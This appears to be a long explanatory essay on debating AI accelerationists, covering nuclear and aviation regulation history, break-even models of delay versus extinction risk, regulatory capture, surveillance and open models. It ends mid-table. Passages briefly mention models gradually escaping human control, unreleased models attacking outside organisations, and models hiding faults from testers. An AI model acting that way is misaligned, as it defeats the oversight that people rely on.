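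Rising costs made the remaining orders less attractive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus calculated in 2016 that construction costs, adjusted for inflation, nearly tripled among reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Regulation caused a good part of this increase. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental harm properly before licensing reactors, and regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes when a plant was half built. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff argued in 1981 that regulators had tightened standards to keep the total risk of an accident from rising as reactors multiplied. He found that between 1971 and 1978 real costs rose by 142% for nuclear plants and 68% for coal plants.

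But rules were only one reason for high costs. In a 2020 study of American nuclear plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Costs, demand and rules affected one another, so dividing the blame exactly would be misleading.

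The accident did more harm to the plants that utilities were still building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for most of a year and then required many changes. Lovering and her co-authors found that the median cost of reactors under construction at the time ended up nearly three times that of earlier ones. The experience probably also discouraged utilities from ordering again when demand recovered.

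Fukushima is a better example. Germany had extended the lives of its reactors only months before the accident in March 2011, but it closed eight of them within days of the accident and the last in 2023. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices in Japan led people to heat their homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident did. A safety advocate can cite this to show how much an accident sets back everyone who wanted the technology, but an accelerationist can also cite it to show that the reaction was worse than the accident.

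### Aviation

Aviation grew enormously under strict safety rules, some of which the industry requested. In the 1920s, frequent crashes discouraged passengers and investors. Aviation leaders urged Congress to act because they thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration, and air traffic kept growing.

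Airlines worldwide carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Flying became far safer over roughly the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's chance of dying fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. At the older rate, nearly 13,000 passengers would have died in 2019, or about 250 a week. Billions of people would probably not have kept buying tickets.

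Air travel also grew because jet engines improved, incomes rose, and fares fell after Congress ended federal control of prices and routes in 1978. Congress left the safety rules in place, so a listener who dislikes regulation in general may like the aviation example more than they first expect. They may also have a good counterexample. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and passengers cross the country no faster today than they did in the 1960s. President Trump ordered the ban's repeal in 2025.

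Aviation also provides an example of a useful precaution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA can't fine anyone, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Investigators can use these reports to learn from a mistake before it kills someone. A similar system for AI companies would partly address the fear that incident reports will be used in lawsuits.

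A safety failure can delay a manufacturer for a long time. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion. But airlines kept flying other aircraft, so the grounding mainly hurt Boeing and its customers. The case gives a company good reason to be careful, but it is weaker support for the claim that one accident will stop a whole industry.

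### Public opinion and data centres in 2026

Many Americans already want AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data published *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, a comparison of five surveys. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls measure general attitudes and don't show which laws people would support, or whether they would vote for a candidate because of them.

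CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres across ten states in the November elections, most of them aimed at restricting construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Data centres supply the computing power for training and running AI, so enough of these votes could slow development without any law about AI models.

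The votes show that public hostility can obstruct AI without a catastrophe. But they also weaken the third step of the argument, because opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and testing whether a model can design a pathogen addresses none of these. A company worried about these votes would do better to pay for its own power supply. An advocate would be wrong to tell an accelerationist that safety testing would have won over the voters of those towns.

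The White House's testing programme fits the argument a little better, because alarm about Mythos was enough to start it, even without a disaster. But the programme was voluntary, so the first response to that alarm was fairly mild.

### Trust and adoption

If trust makes people use AI, companies have a commercial reason to earn it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, people in emerging economies trusted AI more and used it more than people in rich countries. But using a product that works also makes people trust it, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

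Other evidence suggests that people will use AI they distrust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Developers can check code before they run it, which may explain why distrust doesn't stop them from using the tools. Trust probably matters more when users can't check the result and a mistake could injure them.

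Self-driving taxis are an example. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024. Waymo operated similar taxis in the same city under the same regulators. It kept its permits, published comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers, and expanded to more cities. Even someone who cares only about getting self-driving cars as soon as possible has good reason to prefer Waymo's approach.

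### Limits of the argument

The argument works best for persuading companies to prevent visible accidents. After a plane crash, investigators can work out what failed so that later aircraft are safer. A company that fears bad press will spend its safety budget on failures that attract it, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice. It has less reason to spend money on preventing a model from gradually escaping human control, which has no precedent and might produce no warning that the public would notice. If the first such failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to pass harsh rules. Extinction would end progress too, but a listener who thinks it almost impossible needs a separate reason to take it seriously.

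Fear of a backlash can even make companies less safe by encouraging them to hide near misses, as California accused Cruise of doing. An advocate who uses this argument should therefore also ask for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Otherwise the accelerationist could reasonably conclude that good public relations would prevent a backlash as effectively as good engineering.

A long halt needs a different justification. Suppose an accelerationist thinks there is a 20% chance that an accident will lead governments to stop AI for ten years, an expected delay of two years. Precautions that halve the chance save one year on average, so they are worthwhile if they slow AI by less than a year. A five-year pause would prevent only two years of expected delay, even if it removed the danger completely. It could also delay medical research that might have saved lives.

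Modest pacing is much easier to defend this way than a long pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for slower gains in capability but says that "progress will still seem fast". Mowshowitz points out that opponents of pacing who say they want AI to go fast often imagine a speed that is extraordinary by historical standards but well short of runaway self-improvement. A supporter of pacing might accept that speed, so it helps to ask an accelerationist what speed they have in mind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. His case rests on the danger of superintelligence, and an advocate who shares his view should argue for it openly instead of presenting a long pause as a way to go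 faster.

An accelerationist can also reply that harsh rules stop progress whatever prompts them, so people who want progress should oppose them both before and after an accident. The history of nuclear power gives this reply some support, because regulators had made reactors much more expensive before the Three Mile Island accident. Disasters also don't always lead to severe rules. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required companies to tell the public about their toxic chemicals, but left them largely free to make them.

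The advocate can dispute whether opposing every rule will work after a frightening accident. Bhopal happened on another continent, so Congress had less reason to be severe than it would after a similar disaster in Ohio. It may help to ask the accelerationist what they think Congress would pass in the month after an AI system shut down hospitals across several states, and which limits on the government's power they would want in the bill. An accelerationist who can name those limits has a reason to get them into law before such an accident.

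The accelerationist may then say that safety advocates are causing the fear they warn about. This is partly true, since people who say that AI might kill everyone are trying to alarm the public, and a frightened public may support bad laws. An advocate should admit this and be careful not to exaggerate. But advocates did not make Mythos good at hacking or raise anyone's electricity bill, and their silence would not keep the public calm if the accidents continued.

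## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would let doctors cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many of the people who die while companies hold back would otherwise have lived. This is the strongest argument accelerationists have, and someone who accepts the arguments about accidents and backlash can still make it. But an AI catastrophe would also kill people, so both the cost of delay and the risk can be counted in lives.

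### The break-even calculation

Let *m* be the share of people who die each year. With 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people, *m* is about 0.76%. Let *p* be the chance that AI built now would kill everyone, and *q* the chance if companies build it a year later. To make the accelerationist's case as strong as possible, assume that AI ends nearly all deaths if it doesn't kill everyone, and that only people now alive count.

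If companies build AI now, the expected share of today's population that survives is 1 − *p*. If they wait, a share *m* dies during the year and the rest then face the risk *q*, so the expected share is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *q*). Waiting saves lives when

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *m* and rearranging gives

*p* − *q* > *m* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

The left side is how much the delay lowers the risk. When *p* is 20%, the right side is 0.0076 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9924, or about 0.6 percentage points. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to below 19.4%.

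Counting people gives the same answer. The delay causes 62 million deaths, but AI built now would have had a one in five chance of killing those people anyway, so the expected loss is about 50 million lives. Lowering the risk to 8.2 billion people by 0.6 percentage points saves about 50 million lives in expectation.

| Risk if built now | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk the delay must remove |
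|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.76 points | More than all of it |
| 2% | 0.75 points | 37% |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

If *p* is smaller than *m*, a year's delay is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. On these assumptions, the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put the risk at 0.12%, should reject the delay. Ben, the invented accelerationist, puts the risk at 2% and should accept the delay only if he thinks a year's work would remove more than a third of it. For Ana, who puts the risk at 20%, removing about a thirtieth would be enough.

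### Changing the assumptions

AI may do much less for medicine. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, and with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay would fall to about 0.06 percentage points. Counting years of life further weakens the case for building AI. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and AI lowers their death rate by a tenth, giving them about 44. With a 20% chance of immediate death, they could expect fewer than 36 years, so they would be better off without AI until the risk fell below 10%.

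Delaying frontier models by a year might delay cures by less than a year. Biologists could keep using the AI they already have, and new drugs would still need clinical trials. An accelerationist can answer that the most powerful models would make most of the discoveries, so it helps to ask which cures they expect and what is delaying those cures now.

Later years of delay will probably reduce the risk less than the first, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose the first year cuts the risk from 20% to 17%, and each later year cuts it by half as many points as the year before. The second year's cut of 1.5 points and the third year's cut of 0.75 still justify the wait. The fourth year would have to cut the risk by about 0.65 points to be worthwhile, but it cuts it by less than 0.4, so the best delay is three years. A ten-year pause would leave slightly fewer expected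 survivors than no pause at all.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Extinction would prevent all future people from being born, whereas a delay still harms only the people who die during it. If future people together matter nine times as much as people now alive, then at a risk of 20% the cut in risk needed to justify a delay is again about 0.06 percentage points. If they matter thousands of times as much, deaths during the delay hardly affect the result.

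The main cost of delay is then the chance that something AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity during the wait. The annual chance of this replaces *m* in the formula. If it is 0.1%, a year's delay must cut a 20% AI risk by at least 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. People reasonably disagree about whether we owe anything to people who may never exist, but an accelerationist who shares Andreessen's hope for 50 billion people already cares about some of them.

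### What growth and longer lives are worth

Accelerationists also promise wealth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for it. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made the risk figure up for illustration, and chose a growth rate about five times America's historical average to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Society should continue as long as

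annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, or roughly six years of consumption. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% yearly growth the AI provides, so society should start using it. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then offsets the growth.

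How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start the AI at either value of γ.

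Jones then calculated the highest one-time risk worth taking for society to adopt AI, assuming that growth would otherwise be 2% a year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a fall in the death rate can be compared directly with a risk of death and doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Halving the death rate in this model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. An accelerationist who promises cures therefore has a much better case for taking risks than one who promises growth, and it is worth asking which benefit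 a particular accelerationist has in mind.

Giving future generations more weight in Jones's model lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too. But Jones compares having AI with never having it. If the choice is between AI now and AI in ten years, most future generations get the longer lives either way, so the result gives little reason to hurry.

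Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall might be best, but his model leaves out this option. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Accelerationists may like to cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's recent work, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, they would have about 1,400. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the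 chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If waiting can make AI safer, the best choice depends on how quickly the risk falls. The waiting times below come from the simplest timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Fall in the risk per year of waiting | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
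|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. The longest waits come in between.

These waits are probably too short, even for someone who counts only people now alive. Bostrom gets his 40 years from a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. Using the real death rate of 0.76% in the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years, or somewhat less if we account for today's population ageing. An advocate shown the table can therefore accept Bostrom's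 ethics and still dispute his conclusion.

His more detailed models are more useful for deciding when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the actual system and get its help with the research. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also let test results decide the length of the pause, so that the system launches early if it keeps passing and is held back if it keeps failing.

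An accelerationist may find this much easier to accept than a pause today, and it is close to the if-then commitments that the Institute for Progress recommends. But it works only if researchers can safely study the finished system before release, and in July OpenAI models attacked outside organisations while still unreleased. The developer also needs a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work, and Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months.

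The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few executives, even if they sincerely want to cure disease.

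Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out. He had shown in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nonetheless read the paper as a case for accelerationism, which Häggström finds abhorrent. Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient agrees to an operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone.

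### Whether faster growth makes extinction less likely

Some economists argue for faster technological progress even for people whose only concern is humanity's survival. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from the fact that the world is already dangerous. Suppose nuclear weapons and other existing technologies carry a 0.5% chance of extinction each year until new inventions make the world safe. If that takes 40 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress goes twice as fast, the total is under 10%. Stopping progress would be worst, because the annual risk would never end.

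Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. A poor society may accept a dangerous technology because it needs the income, while a rich one can afford to give some up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect the risk to rise at first and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar theory about pollution. In their worked example, the annual risk today is 0.1%, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. An acceleration that itself added a 1.1% risk of extinction would cancel that gain.

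Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about "state risk", the danger of living with technologies that already exist. AI may instead pose mostly "transition risk", the danger of developing and first using something new. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, developing it sooner doesn't change the total, but if haste adds to the risk, going slower is safer. They accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

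They also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures arrive on the old schedule, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. Their main result therefore can't be used to argue for advancing AI faster than the means of controlling it, as some accelerationists want, though supporters of d/acc, who want defences to come first, have more justification for citing it.

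The newsletter Faster, Please! drew a stronger conclusion in *AI acceleration*, which used the paper to argue that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", though it also reported Jones's more cautious findings. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technology. Growth helps in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, and they distance themselves from Andreessen's manifesto on this point. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show whether AI is currently advancing too fast.

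### Using the calculation in a conversation

Ana and Ben might begin by accusing each other of not caring about the sick or about extinction. They could use the break-even formula to discuss a better question, which is how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Ana might propose that researchers spend the year protecting model weights from thieves or finding out whether a model can hide its faults from testers. Ben can then estimate how much of the risk that work would remove. If he says half, the risk falls by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. That is more than the 0.75 points he needs, so he should support the delay. If he says a tenth, he should oppose it, and Ana has no reason to call him callous.

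They could also consider a milder option than a full stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long AI takes to reach a given capability when developers devote a fixed share of growing resources to research. The formula implies that halving that share delays any milestone by less than the time the resources take to double. If computing power doubles every year, a company could move half of its research computing from capabilities to safety and reach each milestone less than a year late. Ben may accept that delay in exchange for twelve months of extra safety work. If he doesn't, he can say how much shorter it would have to be.

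The calculations don't settle who is right about the risk, and the effect of a delay is at least as hard to estimate. Ana can't assume that a year's delay would reduce the risk by 0.6 points just because that reduction is small. If companies merely postponed their releases, the delay might not reduce the risk at all.

A delay could even make AI more dangerous. Rivals might carry on, or a pause might exempt military projects and push the work into secret programmes. Chips could pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. Bostrom adds that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If Ben thinks *q* would be higher than *p*, no argument about the value of future generations will persuade him to wait. Ana would instead have to show how the delay avoids those problems.

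Ben may also reject the arithmetic, whatever its result, because he thinks nobody has the right to keep a treatment from a dying patient. Ana may think that gambling with billions of people's lives requires their consent. The formula measures only how many people survive, so if either of them feels this way, they need to talk about who should be allowed to decide.

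## Answering the fear that regulation concentrates power

Even if Ana and Ben agree on how much risk to accept, Ben may distrust whoever enforces the limit. Some accelerationists expect large companies to write the rules to shut out rivals. Others expect governments to gain surveillance and licensing powers, or to ban open models, whose weights anyone can download. It helps to ask which of these outcomes a person fears most, because an exemption for startups won't reassure someone who fears surveillance, and a promise never to inspect laptops won't help a founder who can't afford lawyers.

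### Large companies writing the rules

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. He compared AI systems to strange creatures that people would rather believe are a pile of clothes on a chair. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

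The charge could be right even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. A cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half of revenue for a startup that earns $10 million. Officials also have to learn how frontier models work, and many of the people who know work for the largest companies. Rules based on these employees' advice will tend to match what their companies already do.

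Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in it, so his praise is unlikely to persuade anyone who suspects the company's motives. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is better evidence. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Anthropic was the only major lab to back the law, which spares most startups entirely. Sacks could answer that he was complaining about state laws in general, and that fifty different laws would hurt startups even if this one didn't.

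*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the essayist Scott Alexander (2026), is the fullest reply to the wider suspicion. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He also points to people who were willing to lose money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI.

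Alexander then shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies to protect. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was not working in technology in 2013 when he took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about the danger of an arms race and his hope that AI organisations could cooperate. Alexander adds that warning of extinction would be a very stupid way to try to make a profit.

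This is strong evidence that the worry is sincere, with two caveats. Alexander describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Researchers who answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. But neither caveat explains why Amodei was discussing extinction before Anthropic existed.

Sincere belief doesn't prevent regulatory capture, though, as Andreessen's example of the Baptists and bootleggers shows. A critic could also cite Alexander's own history, in which an adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. The coalition was meant to avoid a catastrophic arms race, but a startup outside it might reasonably have called it a cartel. An advocate will therefore do better to discuss who pays for a rule and who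 can use it against a competitor.

| Rule design | How it limits capture | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Small developers avoid the fixed costs | A cheap model may be dangerous, and a growing firm faces a sudden jump in costs |
| Exemption or lighter duties for small developers | A startup spends its money on its product | Large customers may demand full compliance anyway |
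| Disclosure instead of a licence | Nobody can keep a newcomer off the market | The government cannot stop a dangerous release |
| Standards that specify a result, not a method | A newcomer can use a cheaper technique | Results such as "safe enough" are hard to measure |
| Published drafts open to comment | Small firms and open-model developers can object in time | Large companies can still send more lawyers |

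Thresholds help startups the most, but they go out of date. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, rejected the claim that SB 1047 threatened open-source AI, because few models cost enough to fall under the bill. He later saw a larger problem in the Chinese company DeepSeek's training of a nearly top-quality model for a reported $6 million. If dangerous models become that cheap, lawmakers will have to choose between exempting them and regulating small developers. A revenue threshold has a similar gap, because a lab with rich investors can build a powerful model before it sells anything.

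The secrecy around the White House's testing framework shows that voluntary programmes can favour large companies too. An accelerationist who worries about regulatory capture has good reason to want the testing criteria published, whether or not the programme is compulsory.

### Surveillance and licensing

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder behind d/acc, takes catastrophic AI risk seriously and also explains well why people fear a powerful regulator. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) starts from the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even despots have had limited attention and depended on local officials, so their opponents could find somewhere to regroup. AI can remove that protection by interpreting everything that cameras and phones collect. An army of robots would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse an order. A government that decides who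 may use advanced AI could keep these tools and deny them to its opponents.

Licensing could also fail to cover the most dangerous developers. Buterin considers militaries the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and expects governments to exempt militaries and the companies that work closely with them from any safety law. thedavidsj adds in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that severe controls bring catastrophic risks of their own, which grow as the controls become more severe.

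The strength of this objection depends on what officials have to watch. Alexander supports "Plan A", under which the United States and China would each know where the other's advanced AI chips were, so that neither could secretly break an agreement to limit AI. Critics called this a "global panopticon", and Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Askwho, who published an audio version, contrasts the critics' picture with inspections, paperwork, security standards and higher costs for a few powerful companies.

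That is a good reply as long as frontier AI needs enormous data centres, because an inspector can count chips in a warehouse without reading anyone's messages. But Buterin expects that in about five years, a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. A government that wanted to keep enforcing the same limit would then have to inspect laptops. An advocate of chip controls should say in advance whether the controls would end at that point. If they wouldn't, the accelerationist is right to worry about surveillance.

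### Bans on open models

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it, restrict it or refuse service to a customer. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer decides later. Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, thinks that if people come to depend on AI for everything, this could determine whether they live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission, which makes it easier to find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

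In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open models. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander found this position ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. A supporter of open models could easily read the statement as a case for banning the best ones.

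Every side of this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while a company like Anthropic, which charges for access to closed models, loses customers to free ones. Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest has kept the discussion shallow. An advocate who accuses Nvidia of defending its sales should expect to hear the same accusation about Anthropic.

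Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open models, and so has he. He doubts that open release will last, because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. But he would rather wait for an incident to convince the public than use political capital on a ban now. Advocates who take his position can truthfully tell an accelerationist that they are not asking for a ban. They should also admit that open developers may be unable to meet some other proposed requirements, such as being able to shut a model down.

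### How AI could concentrate power without regulation

Rejecting regulation doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed. Andreessen's worry about whoever controls AI applies equally to an unregulated company. Buterin observed in 2023 that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He worried that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

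Many opponents of regulation hope that competition will prevent this by producing lots of AIs of similar strength. Buterin has tried to maintain such a balance in Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the computers that keep the network secure. Its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He expects a balance between AIs to be even less stable, since a system that can improve itself may quickly surpass the others. An accelerationist who relies on competition should be able to explain what would stop the leader in that case.

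Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. The possible monopolists included a company, a government and an international body. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. People who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust central authority more than most, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They are more relevant to techno-optimists, who may dislike a single winner even more than a pause.

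Even Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, shares the fear of concentrated power. He and Buterin discussed it in April 2026, along with open source and whether anyone can steer AI progress, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). An advocate could build on that shared fear by proposing rules that apply only to the leading labs, such as a duty to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. This would give rivals and voters some warning that one company is pulling ahead.

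### Toner on experiment and competition

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that critics of AI safety often have a good complaint but describe it badly. She denies that safety advocates are against technology or afraid of every risk, and thinks the critics' real objection is to "stasis". The term comes from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts stasis, a regulated, engineered world, with "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition.

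Toner finds plenty of stasis in the safety community. The worst example she gives is Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and Bostrom argues that if one might come out, society would need constant worldwide surveillance to be able to deal with it. Toner also criticises the assumption that fewer AI projects would be safer, and the push for licensing in 2023. That August she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, which concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time.

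But she also thinks advanced AI threatens dynamism. If AI systems take over, or a small group uses them to seize power, people can no longer experiment and compete. She wouldn't count an economy full of inventive machines as dynamism worth having, because human agency is part of dynamism's value. This gives accelerationists a reason to care about loss of control even if they dislike caution.

Postrel's rules for a dynamic society let people act on their own knowledge, make commitments that others can enforce, and criticise and compete freely. Toner thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and independent auditing fit these rules well. She also values open models, with some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases a frontier model openly. These policies are easier to defend to a libertarian than licensing.

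She admits that she has no full solution. If there is a "black ball", a technology that would destroy civilisation unless a central authority controlled it, she expects that we are probably doomed. She replies that many technologies are grey, not black, and that their danger depends on the society that uses them. This will not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence is a black ball, but someone who is unsure can still accept her point that a policy designed only for black balls does a lot of harm if there aren't any.

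### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Toner leaves open what people should build. Buterin proposed an answer in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that delaying technology has enormous costs, and he had some sympathy for e/acc. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit would not by itself lead in the right direction. He called his proposal d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The programme is to speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, and that work without a central authority.

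Buterin argues that freedom is easier to keep where defence is easy. He thinks Switzerland has been able to leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. If attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong protector, who may then stay in power for good. Better defences would therefore reduce the demand for the surveillance that accelerationists fear.

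| Danger | Defensive technologies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
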